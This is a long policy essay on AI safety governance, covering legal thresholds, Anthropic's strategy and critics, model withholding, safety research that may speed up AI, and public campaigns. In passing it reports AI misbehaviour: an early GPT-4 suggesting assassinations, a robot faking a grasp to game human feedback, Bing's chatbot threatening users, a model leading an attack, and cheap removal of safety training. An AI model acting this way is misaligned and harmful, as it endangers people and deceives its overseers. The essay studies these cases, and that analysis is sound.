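An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but they may renew it out of habit. The section of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect phone records was due to expire in 2005, and Congress kept extending it until 2020. An expiry date can also end a useful law by accident. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme that protected chemical plants against terrorism, and federal inspectors lost their authority to check the plants' security.

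It therefore makes sense to put expiry dates mainly on the powers that officials could most easily abuse, such as the power to block a model. Duties to report accidents do less harm if they stay in force too long, and if they expired, the government would have less evidence for deciding what to do next.

Thresholds need revision much more often than a legislature can manage. The EU has partly prepared for this by letting the Commission exempt a model above the compute threshold or add one below it. LawAI recommends similarly letting California add new kinds of reportable incidents under SB 53 without passing another law. It also recommends requiring developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of the compute used to train them.

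Adjustable rules make it harder for companies to plan. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act is less stable because it leaves so much room for experiments and later learning. Adjustable rules also give officials more discretion, which they could use to favour or punish particular companies. Legislators can limit both problems by deciding in advance how an agency may change a threshold. For example, the agency could revise the threshold once a year, publish the test results behind its decision, and give companies three months' notice. If a model below the threshold showed a dangerous ability in independent tests, the agency could act at once, but a court would review the decision within weeks.

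## Safety efforts by companies and researchers that may add to the danger

American law mostly leaves developers to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so much of the work of making AI safe falls to them. Critics think some of this work adds to the danger. A company that builds frontier AI to make it safer also adds a competitor to the race. Safety research can also make AI more useful, or make people trust it more, before it makes AI safe.

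### The race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei writes that a careful developer could reduce the risk from the whole industry through what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies could adopt the safety methods Anthropic published. Its good practices would attract talented people, and rivals would have to match those practices to compete for that talent. Its detailed reports on risk would help the public oversee AI.

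Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The strategy works best for a company in the lead, though it doesn't depend on building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He also says the overall risk from AI should be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist, a demanding test that a company can fail even if it is safer than all its rivals.

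Suppose two companies are building frontier AI, and each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 19 per cent. A third, safer company then joins them, with a 5 per cent chance of causing one. If nothing else changes, the total rises to 23 per cent. To bring it back to 19 per cent, the newcomer would have to persuade both rivals to cut their risk to about 7.7 per cent each. If it had replaced one of them instead, the total would have fallen to 14.5 per cent.

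Anthropic hasn't visibly displaced another AI developer. OpenAI and Google carried on, and Meta and xAI have joined the race. The case for Anthropic therefore depends mostly on how much it has influenced the others.

### What companies copied, and what they dropped

OpenAI began with a similar aim. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI, and said it would be free from the need to make money. In 2018 it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. It has since raised many billions of dollars from investors and become one of the fastest companies in the race. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that concern about large-scale risks helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.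 Google would have worked on AI without any of them, but fear of AI probably added competitors, and in race models more competitors usually mean more danger.

The best evidence for Amodei's theory is the spread of written safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, an idea that METR's researchers had helped develop. OpenAI published its own three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. A California law then required large developers to publish theirs. Anthropic may deserve some credit for that law, since legislators found it easier to require something that leading companies already did.

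Companies also seem to compete on safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Even if Mistral is right about its own grade, concern for reputation drives some companies to improve much more than others.

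Companies can also follow each other in loosening restrictions. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether that made the world more dangerous, but it suggests that a company finds a restriction harder to keep once its rivals have dropped it.

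### The withdrawn promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She thinks its policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms. For example, criminals have used Claude to commit fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government.

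A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company most wants to keep going. Anthropic withdrew its promise in that situation, so other companies' voluntary promises deserve less trust too. OpenAI's record supports this. In 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It disbanded the team doing this research less than a year later, and people familiar with the team said it never received that much compute.

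Still, Anthropic changed its promise openly, before it had to break it. It has since delayed its next training run and paused the release of new advanced models. These steps may have done more for safety than a promise the company had not yet had to keep. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next year, and it can infer little about that from voluntary steps.

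### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". The signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single it out because it presents itself as an AI safety company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories six days after publication.

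The signatories rarely agree about AI. They include safety researchers, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they all thought it was dangerous for a company to mistake its own dominance for "the greater good". The range of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it does little to support any particular remedy, because an accelerationist and a campaigner for a pause would want opposite laws.

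The Center for AI Safety makes three more specific charges, which vary in strength:

- **Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but presents it to investors as an advantage.** Amodei accepts much of the tension behind this charge. He replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record "validates the overall strategy".
- **It weakened its safety policy.** This is true of the promise to pause. The statement's claim that Anthropic did so "quietly" is unfair, at least about February, because the company announced the change.
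- **It lobbied to weaken safety bills.** The record here is mixed. Anthropic supported several states' transparency laws. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state law that he couldn't call it clearly better than nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to pass stricter rules.

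"Not safe" could mean less safe than other AI companies or less safe than the danger requires. Mowshowitz, writing before the statement, thought a company could be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short. In his view, Anthropic looks good to people who think AI's problems are hard but solvable by a careful, well-run company, while people who think the problems are far harder than that see grim prospects for every developer, including Anthropic.

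Nate Soares, who signed the statement, focuses on what Anthropic owes everyone else. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure whether being safer than the competition makes it right to build a technology that threatens everyone. But he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason must do everything they can to "change the circumstances" that make building it seem necessary. Amodei's proposals for a speed limit and a law go some way towards this, but they came five years after the company's founding, when it was already in the lead.

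Some of Anthropic's staff share these doubts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September. Fortune (2026) reports his view that both companies care more about beating their competitors than about safety.

The campaign against Anthropic could backfire if companies conclude that promising safety only attracts criticism, and so stop making promises they could be accused of breaking. But if nobody criticised companies that fell short of their promises, they could gain a reputation for safety without earning it, and companies would not compete to be safer. Critics can reduce the risk by judging every developer on the same list of practices, so that companies that promise nothing are criticised too.

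### Models that stay inside the company

A company can restrict access to a dangerous model instead of pausing. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws for general release, and gave selected organisations early access so they could repair their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable. Days later the US government ordered restrictions on the new model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The public waited about two months for comparable abilities, which gave organisations useful time to repair software, but many hospitals and small companies would need much longer.

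Keeping a model internal mainly prevents misuse by outsiders. It does much less about other dangers, and may increase some.

| Danger | Likely effect of keeping a model internal |
|---|---|
| Criminals misuse the model | Lower, unless someone steals it |
| The model attacks outsiders during tests | Little change |
| The model helps to build a stronger successor | No change, or higher if more compute goes to research |
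| The company uses the model to gain power | Higher, because nobody else has an equal one |
| The public and lawmakers overlook a new ability | Higher, because fewer people can examine the model |

The Hugging Face attack is an example of the second danger, since the model that led it was never meant for release. The third danger depends on what a company does with chips that would otherwise serve customers. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it can direct to research, customers or internal use. He also cites the 2026 accounts of one leading developer, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Holding back a model may therefore reduce a company's income more than it slows its research.

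A release also gives outsiders information. Users find faults that testers missed, rivals and academics run their own tests, and legislators can see what AI now does. When companies keep their best models internal, these people can study only older ones. A company that keeps a model internal for safety should therefore let outside evaluators examine it, tell the government what it can do, and limit its use in AI research. If the company does none of this, withholding the model reduces only part of the danger and hides most of it from outsiders.

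### How safety research can speed up AI

Researchers who never build a frontier model can still help make such models more capable. A capability side effect is a gain in AI capability that comes from work meant to improve safety. The best-known example is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

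Safety researchers wanted to train AI with human feedback because nobody can write a formula for what people want. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train a small language model, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same method, later that year.

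Guest and colleagues describe how such a success speeds up AI. Customers pay more for a helpful model, and the developer can spend the income on training the next one. Competitors also invest more, as Google's parent company reportedly did when it declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release. A more useful model also helps researchers build its successor.

It's hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Companies had commercial reasons to make chatbots that followed instructions, and someone would probably have found a way. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that avoiding it would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated their models until someone worked out how to make them useful. On this view, human feedback brought progress forward but made later progress less sudden. The method also made models safer in some ways, since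 developers use it to train them to refuse harmful requests.

Training a model to please its users can raise the risk of misuse. For example, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 only to be as helpful as possible and added training against harm later. It never intended to release the early version. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, that version suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them.

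Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem, because safety work does harm if it advances dangerous abilities faster than safeguards. They say that studying how a model works inside could also cause this problem by suggesting better designs. One group of researchers said such work had inspired a new way for models to handle much longer texts. Guest and colleagues add that scientists can present ordinary AI research as safety research to win grants, and that warnings about how powerful AI might become can persuade people to build it.

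They expect accidental discoveries to matter little, because so many people are already trying to improve AI on purpose. The effect of useful safety methods on investment seems more important. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing safety research's share of compute before knowing how well the research works, unless the research also advances capability.

Their main remedy is for governments and charities to fund work that reduces danger much more than it makes AI useful. Companies already have good reason to pay for work that makes AI useful, so public money may only replace theirs. Better candidates include methods for detecting unusual behaviour and experiments that deliberately give a small model a dangerous trait so that researchers can study it. Applicants would have to explain why their project reduces risk, and outside experts would try to prove them wrong. Researchers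 could also share some findings only with people working on safeguards, but this would make it harder for other scientists to check them.

### When a safer model is more dangerous to release

Safety work can also change people's decisions for the worse. Guest and colleagues worry first about a false sense of security. In one experiment, a robot trained with human feedback to grasp objects instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Developers who trust a method like this may release a model that only appears safe. Or the method may work on today's models but fail on stronger ones, after governments have become less cautious.

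Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't train its Bing chatbot better before releasing it in 2023. The chatbot's threats to users did little harm and alerted people to a problem that existing methods might only have covered up. This is plausible, but it can't be the basis for a safety policy, because a company that left faults in a model to educate the public couldn't be sure they would stay harmless. The company could get most of the benefit by publishing the faults it found and saying whether it expected its repairs to work on stronger models.

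Another problem, which Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley", arises even if everyone knows exactly how safe a model is. A company gets much of the profit from releasing a model but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong, so it may release a model whose risks are acceptable to it but not to society.

For example, suppose a release earns a company 10 and an accident costs it 50. Society, including the company, gains 20 from the release and loses 1,000 in an accident. The company releases the model if the chance of an accident is below 20 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 2 per cent.

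| Chance of an accident | Company's average result from release | Does it release the model? | Society's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 10% | +5 | Yes | −80 |
| 1% | +9.5 | Yes | +10 |

In this example, safety research that cuts the chance of an accident from 30 to 10 per cent makes society worse off, because it leads the company to release the model. The research would be valuable if it continued until the chance was 1 per cent. The cut to 10 per cent would do no harm if a regulator could block the release, or if the company had to pay for half of society's loss. With that liability, an accident would cost the company 500, so it would wait until the chance was below 2 per cent. As with other kinds of liability, this works only if the company has 500 to lose.

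The valley is a reason to limit releases while safety research continues. It gives little reason to stop the research, which is needed to reach the far side. Guest and colleagues also recommend better security, so that a reckless group can't steal a half-safe model and release it.

Their final problem is that an AI that reliably does what its developer intends does more harm if the developer is malicious. A dictator could use one for mass surveillance without worrying that it would malfunction or disobey. Safeguards against misuse by ordinary users wouldn't stop a dictator who controls those safeguards. Someone who obtains a copy of a model can also remove most of its safety training, and in 2023 doing so cost only a few hundred dollars. To prevent this, governments would have to control access to large amounts of compute and help companies protect their models. Those measures also concentrate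 power, which is much of what the MisAnthropic signatories fear.

Guest and colleagues are confident that public institutions can manage all four problems well enough for safety research to do much more good than harm. They rank the problems only roughly and measure none of them, so their conclusion is a judgement, but each problem has a remedy that lets the research continue.

### A climb to Armageddon

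The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) reach a much more radical conclusion in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?". They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. They think AI safety measures may work like the chalk, and argue from four premises:

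1. AI will fail at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If the premises are true, we shouldn't try to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle and ask readers to decide which premise to give up. They don't object to safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

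Few people would reject the fourth premise, and the third is plausible for any measure that prevents accidents without slowing AI down. The first two are much easier to doubt. To test them, suppose AI develops for ten years and is then safe. A failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and that figure doubles every year, reaching 512 in the tenth. Safety measures reduce the yearly chance of failure.

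| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of any failure in ten years | Average damage if the first failure ends development | Average damage if development continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 512 |
| 10% | 65% | 45 | 102 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the first failure ends development, the argument is partly right. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 10 per cent makes the average damage nine times as high, because AI is usually far more powerful by the time it fails. So even without the first premise, safety measures do good only if they bring the yearly chance down to about 0.5 per cent or less. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they can, because every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety also needs fine control, whereas almost any misuse of great power does damage.

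If development continues after a failure, safety measures help at every level, because an early accident doesn't prevent a later one and society suffers both. The argument therefore depends on its second premise, that a whole future can be judged by its first disaster. This makes sense for the climber, because a fall ends the climb, but OpenAI delayed some training after the Hugging Face attack and then continued. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would be more likely to stop AI permanently, though the use of nuclear power continued after Chernobyl.

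To the related objection that people learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies to each new attempt at developing AI just as it did to the first. That would be true if developers started from scratch each time, but they keep their chips, their methods and usually their models, so they would resume close to the point they had reached when they failed. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that someone who can stop a terrorist from blowing up a village should do so, even if the terrorist will later blow up a town and a city regardless. They think AI is different because a later catastrophe isn't certain and an early disaster might make it less likely.

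That could happen, but the argument then depends on how people react to accidents. Any benefit from that reaction would also have to outweigh the deaths in the early disaster. The argument doesn't count against a pause, since a pause keeps the climber from going higher. Cappelen and colleagues say that anyone who accepts their reasoning might favour a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. Their argument applies best to repairs that hide minor failures while a model's underlying faults grow, which is close to the false sense of security that Guest and colleagues describe.

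### The dismissals at OpenAI

Good safety research also does little if researchers can't report what they find. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

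Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential and both sides have reasons to present it in their own favour. The dismissals don't prove retaliation, since an AI company has to protect its secrets from theft and safety staff can mishandle information like anyone else. But confidentiality rules would also be a convenient way to punish employees who told an evaluator something embarrassing.

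The dismissals can do harm even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know exactly what they may tell METR will probably tell it less, and evaluators inside a company depend on frank conversations with its staff. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. California's SB 53 may not help, because it protects reports to public authorities and certain people inside the company, which doesn't include METR.

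Companies could prevent much of this by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what staff may discuss with the evaluator. If a company wanted to dismiss someone over such a conversation, an independent arbitrator could first read the evidence in confidence. The company could still protect its secrets, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether a safety researcher had said too much.

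### What universities can do

A tenured professor can publish evidence that a company's safety method doesn't work without losing their job. About half of the people listed on the MisAnthropic Statement's website are academics, who risked much less by signing than an Anthropic employee with shares in the company would have. Being freer to speak doesn't make them right, and a Fields Medal in mathematics doesn't qualify someone to judge an AI company.

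Universities can also take on research that companies neglect. Guest and colleagues give several reasons companies spend too little on preventing large-scale harm. Competition pushes them to spend on capability instead, progress on safety is harder to see and measure, and other people would bear most of the damage. A university lab has no product to sell, so it can spend years on a method that makes AI safer without making it more useful. Academics can also check other people's evidence, as when Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, recalculated METR's time horizons.

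However, universities can't see most of what matters inside companies. They have far less compute and mostly study models that anyone can download or use. Those models trail the best public ones by only a few months, but a company's internal models may be further ahead, and a safety method that works on an older model may fail on them. Many AI researchers also depend on companies for grants, computing or their next job. Academic work can have capability side effects too, since university researchers did much of the work on the long-text method that drew on safety research.

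Public money could solve part of this by paying for compute, if funders choose projects by how much danger they reduce. Access to unreleased models is harder to provide, because companies have good reasons to limit it. A government could require each frontier developer to let a few academic teams study its internal models under strict security. The company could ask a team to remove details that would help a thief or a competitor, but it couldn't choose the teams or stop them from publishing their conclusions.

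## When public campaigns help and when they do harm

Researchers can show that a danger exists, but they can't make a legislature act on it. Campaigners try to do that by winning over voters and politicians. Critics say that campaigns about AI danger can backfire in four ways:

1. Early alarms that don't come true cost campaigners their credibility.
2. Talk of AI's power attracts investors and armies.
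3. The issue splits along party lines, so each party blocks the other's bills.
4. Talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now.

### False alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. The company published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two recent graduates had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

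Some AI researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt, and opponents of AI safety rules still bring it up. OpenAI had been more careful than the headlines. It called the staged release an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. But people who hear "too dangerous" and then see no harm follow are unlikely to remember the caveats.

In other fields, false alarms can lead to deaths. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in places where forecasters had issued more false warnings. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

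The record for AI is more reassuring. Officials still acted on a warning about a new model years after the one about GPT-2. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model's hacking ability led the Trump administration to set up voluntary reviews of new models, according to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, because it could give software companies actual flaws to repair, while OpenAI could only describe what people might do with its model. People can therefore still take a warning seriously after earlier false ones if outsiders can check it. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction in this way, so campaigners who attach a date to one take a bigger risk with their credibility.

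### Advertising AI's power

Warnings about AI helped attract funding for it in the early years. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, partly by getting many people interested in it.

Warnings are much harder to blame for the later boom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry. The dates support this, since Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the open letter calling for a pause.

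A more serious concern is that warnings about AI could encourage armies to pursue it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, while Germany never came close to building a weapon. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, warns that superintelligence could overpower any country's security forces, and concludes that no country has an interest in building it. That follows only if officials also believe they would lose control of it. A general who believes superintelligence would be that powerful, but doubts that his country would lose control of it, has a reason to want it first.

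The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, before most politicians had heard much about the risk of extinction from AI. By 2026, AI's achievements in hacking and mathematics were drawing attention to its power, so campaigners probably add little to that.

### Party lines

Climate change shows how far opinion on an issue can split by party. In 1998 just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans did.

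Politicians have not split over AI in this way so far. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives much of the credit to figures on the populist right, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. That autumn Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, both called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British members of Parliament signed a letter supporting a ban in September 2026, including members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties.

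The American bills that go furthest come from the left. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders followed his data-centre bill with another, written with Representative Greg Casar. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. If Republicans come to see limits on AI as Sanders's cause, a Democratic Congress could spend two years passing bills that a Republican president vetoes.

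### Extinction and present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses it among other attempts to dismiss the subject. The complaint assumes that people who worry more about extinction will worry less about biased software, misinformation or lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments (the hypotheses were recorded beforehand) with 10,800 people. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.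 Everyone then rated what AI might do.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. A dash means that the paper reports no comparable effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
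| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the two effects in the first row and the 0.18 in the second remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall of 0.42 came very close to significance and is the only result that fits the distraction theory, but it did not appear in the larger third study. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

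This is good evidence of what people think just after reading the news, but it can't show how ministers divide their time or charities their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

Governments' actions give mixed evidence on whether campaigns about extinction draw attention away from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after leading scientists and company heads signed a statement on extinction, dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as catastrophic risks. But when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias. Ministers presented this as a turn towards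 crime and national security, so campaigns about extinction may have had little to do with it.

Talk of extinction may be a weak way to recruit supporters, though. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that threats to jobs, relationships and mental health move people more. They work for campaign and policy groups, so they know the practical problem well but also have a strategy to promote.

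### Disruptive protest

Some campaigners want to copy the climate movement's tactics, which carries risks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist, said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, condemned violence.

But radical groups can make moderate ones more popular. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants first read about either a peaceful or a radical campaign group. The radical animal-rights group blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails on the streets, and the radical climate group threw stones at cars. Everyone then read the same description of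 a second, peaceful group.

After reading about radical tactics, people supported the peaceful group slightly more, with average support rising from 5.0 to 5.3 in the first experiment and from 69 to 73, on a different scale, in the second. The radical groups lost support. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar pattern from studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Disruptive activists alienated people, but the researchers found no evidence that the wider climate cause suffered.

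Simpson and colleagues also varied what the first group demanded. Support for the moderate group did not differ significantly between people who read a demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year and those who read a demand to phase out some uses over 15 years. Most campaigners for a ban on superintelligence combine a radical demand with peaceful methods, so these experiments give no reason to expect that their demand will make milder laws more popular.

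Real campaigns also depend on journalists to convey their message. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines a British group that threw soup at a Van Gogh painting and disrupted sports events. Just Stop Oil got far more coverage than Greenpeace, but databases classified most of the articles under civil unrest or crime, and almost as many under tennis as under climate change. The protests didn't turn the public against climate policy, and they forced politicians to discuss new oil and gas licences. Their effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

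These results apply only partly to AI. Most people in Britain had known about climate change for years, so a few protests could hardly change their views on it. Many people are still forming a view of AI and may base it on the first campaigners they notice. The experiments also presented the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast stronger than it would be in ordinary life. Leicht points out that radicals help moderates only if the public can tell them apart. AI safety groups often share funders, so opponents can easily present them as one movement.

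### Polls, elections and data centres in 2026

By 2026 American campaigners had a sympathetic public. In October the polling partnership AP-NORC published a survey, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A Gallup poll a year earlier had found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. But people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, so these answers don't show how many would change their vote over AI.

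The November midterms suggest that few did. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that AI decided hardly any contests beyond some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI laws had become much more likely. A group's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because groups often back candidates who would have won anyway, and the Democrats won by wide margins. Politicians may still conclude that they can support AI rules without losing their seats to industry money, which would be useful.

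Candidates from both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The fight over data centres is the most developed popular campaign against AI. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025.

These campaigners can win because a county can refuse a building permit. But companies can then build elsewhere, as they could under Sanders's national moratorium, and a local refusal gives nobody the power to inspect a dangerous model.

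### Whether to demand a ban now

Leicht thinks a popular movement would waste the influence that AI safety advocates already have. A movement needs simple, lasting demands, but useful policies keep changing. A movement founded on pausing AI at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. A popular movement would also attract people with other grievances against technology companies, and they could take it over. And if wealthy funders built the movement, politicians might dismiss even genuine public concern as manufactured.

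In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht adds that once voters care strongly about an AI issue, the economy and party politics determine what happens, and the details of laws get worse. He would keep policies that need precision, such as frontier safety rules and treaties, out of the public argument for as long as possible. Where attention is inevitable, as with jobs, he would give politicians good proposals before they need them. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he also argues that it's too early to design policy for superintelligence, because until human-level AI is in wide use, nobody will know enough about what comes next and voters won't support measures on the necessary scale.

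Miotti thinks waiting that long could make a ban impossible. He says no known method would let people control AI much smarter than themselves, and cites Amodei's estimate that we understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. Governments could enforce a ban today because one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them, and satellites can see the data centres. But cheaper training could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

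Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence on its own and then assemble a coalition of countries. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he recalls that before the first atomic test, scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found it extremely unlikely. AI scientists have no such reassuring calculation. On 8 September, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, but the government opposes it.

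Leicht and Miotti disagree mainly about timing. Leicht says his argument on timing doesn't apply if human-level AI very rapidly leads to superintelligence. He expects the transition to take years, which would leave time to write policy. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes that assumption riskier than it used to be. Miotti's call to ban superintelligence also avoids one of Leicht's objections, because it won't go out of date with the next model.

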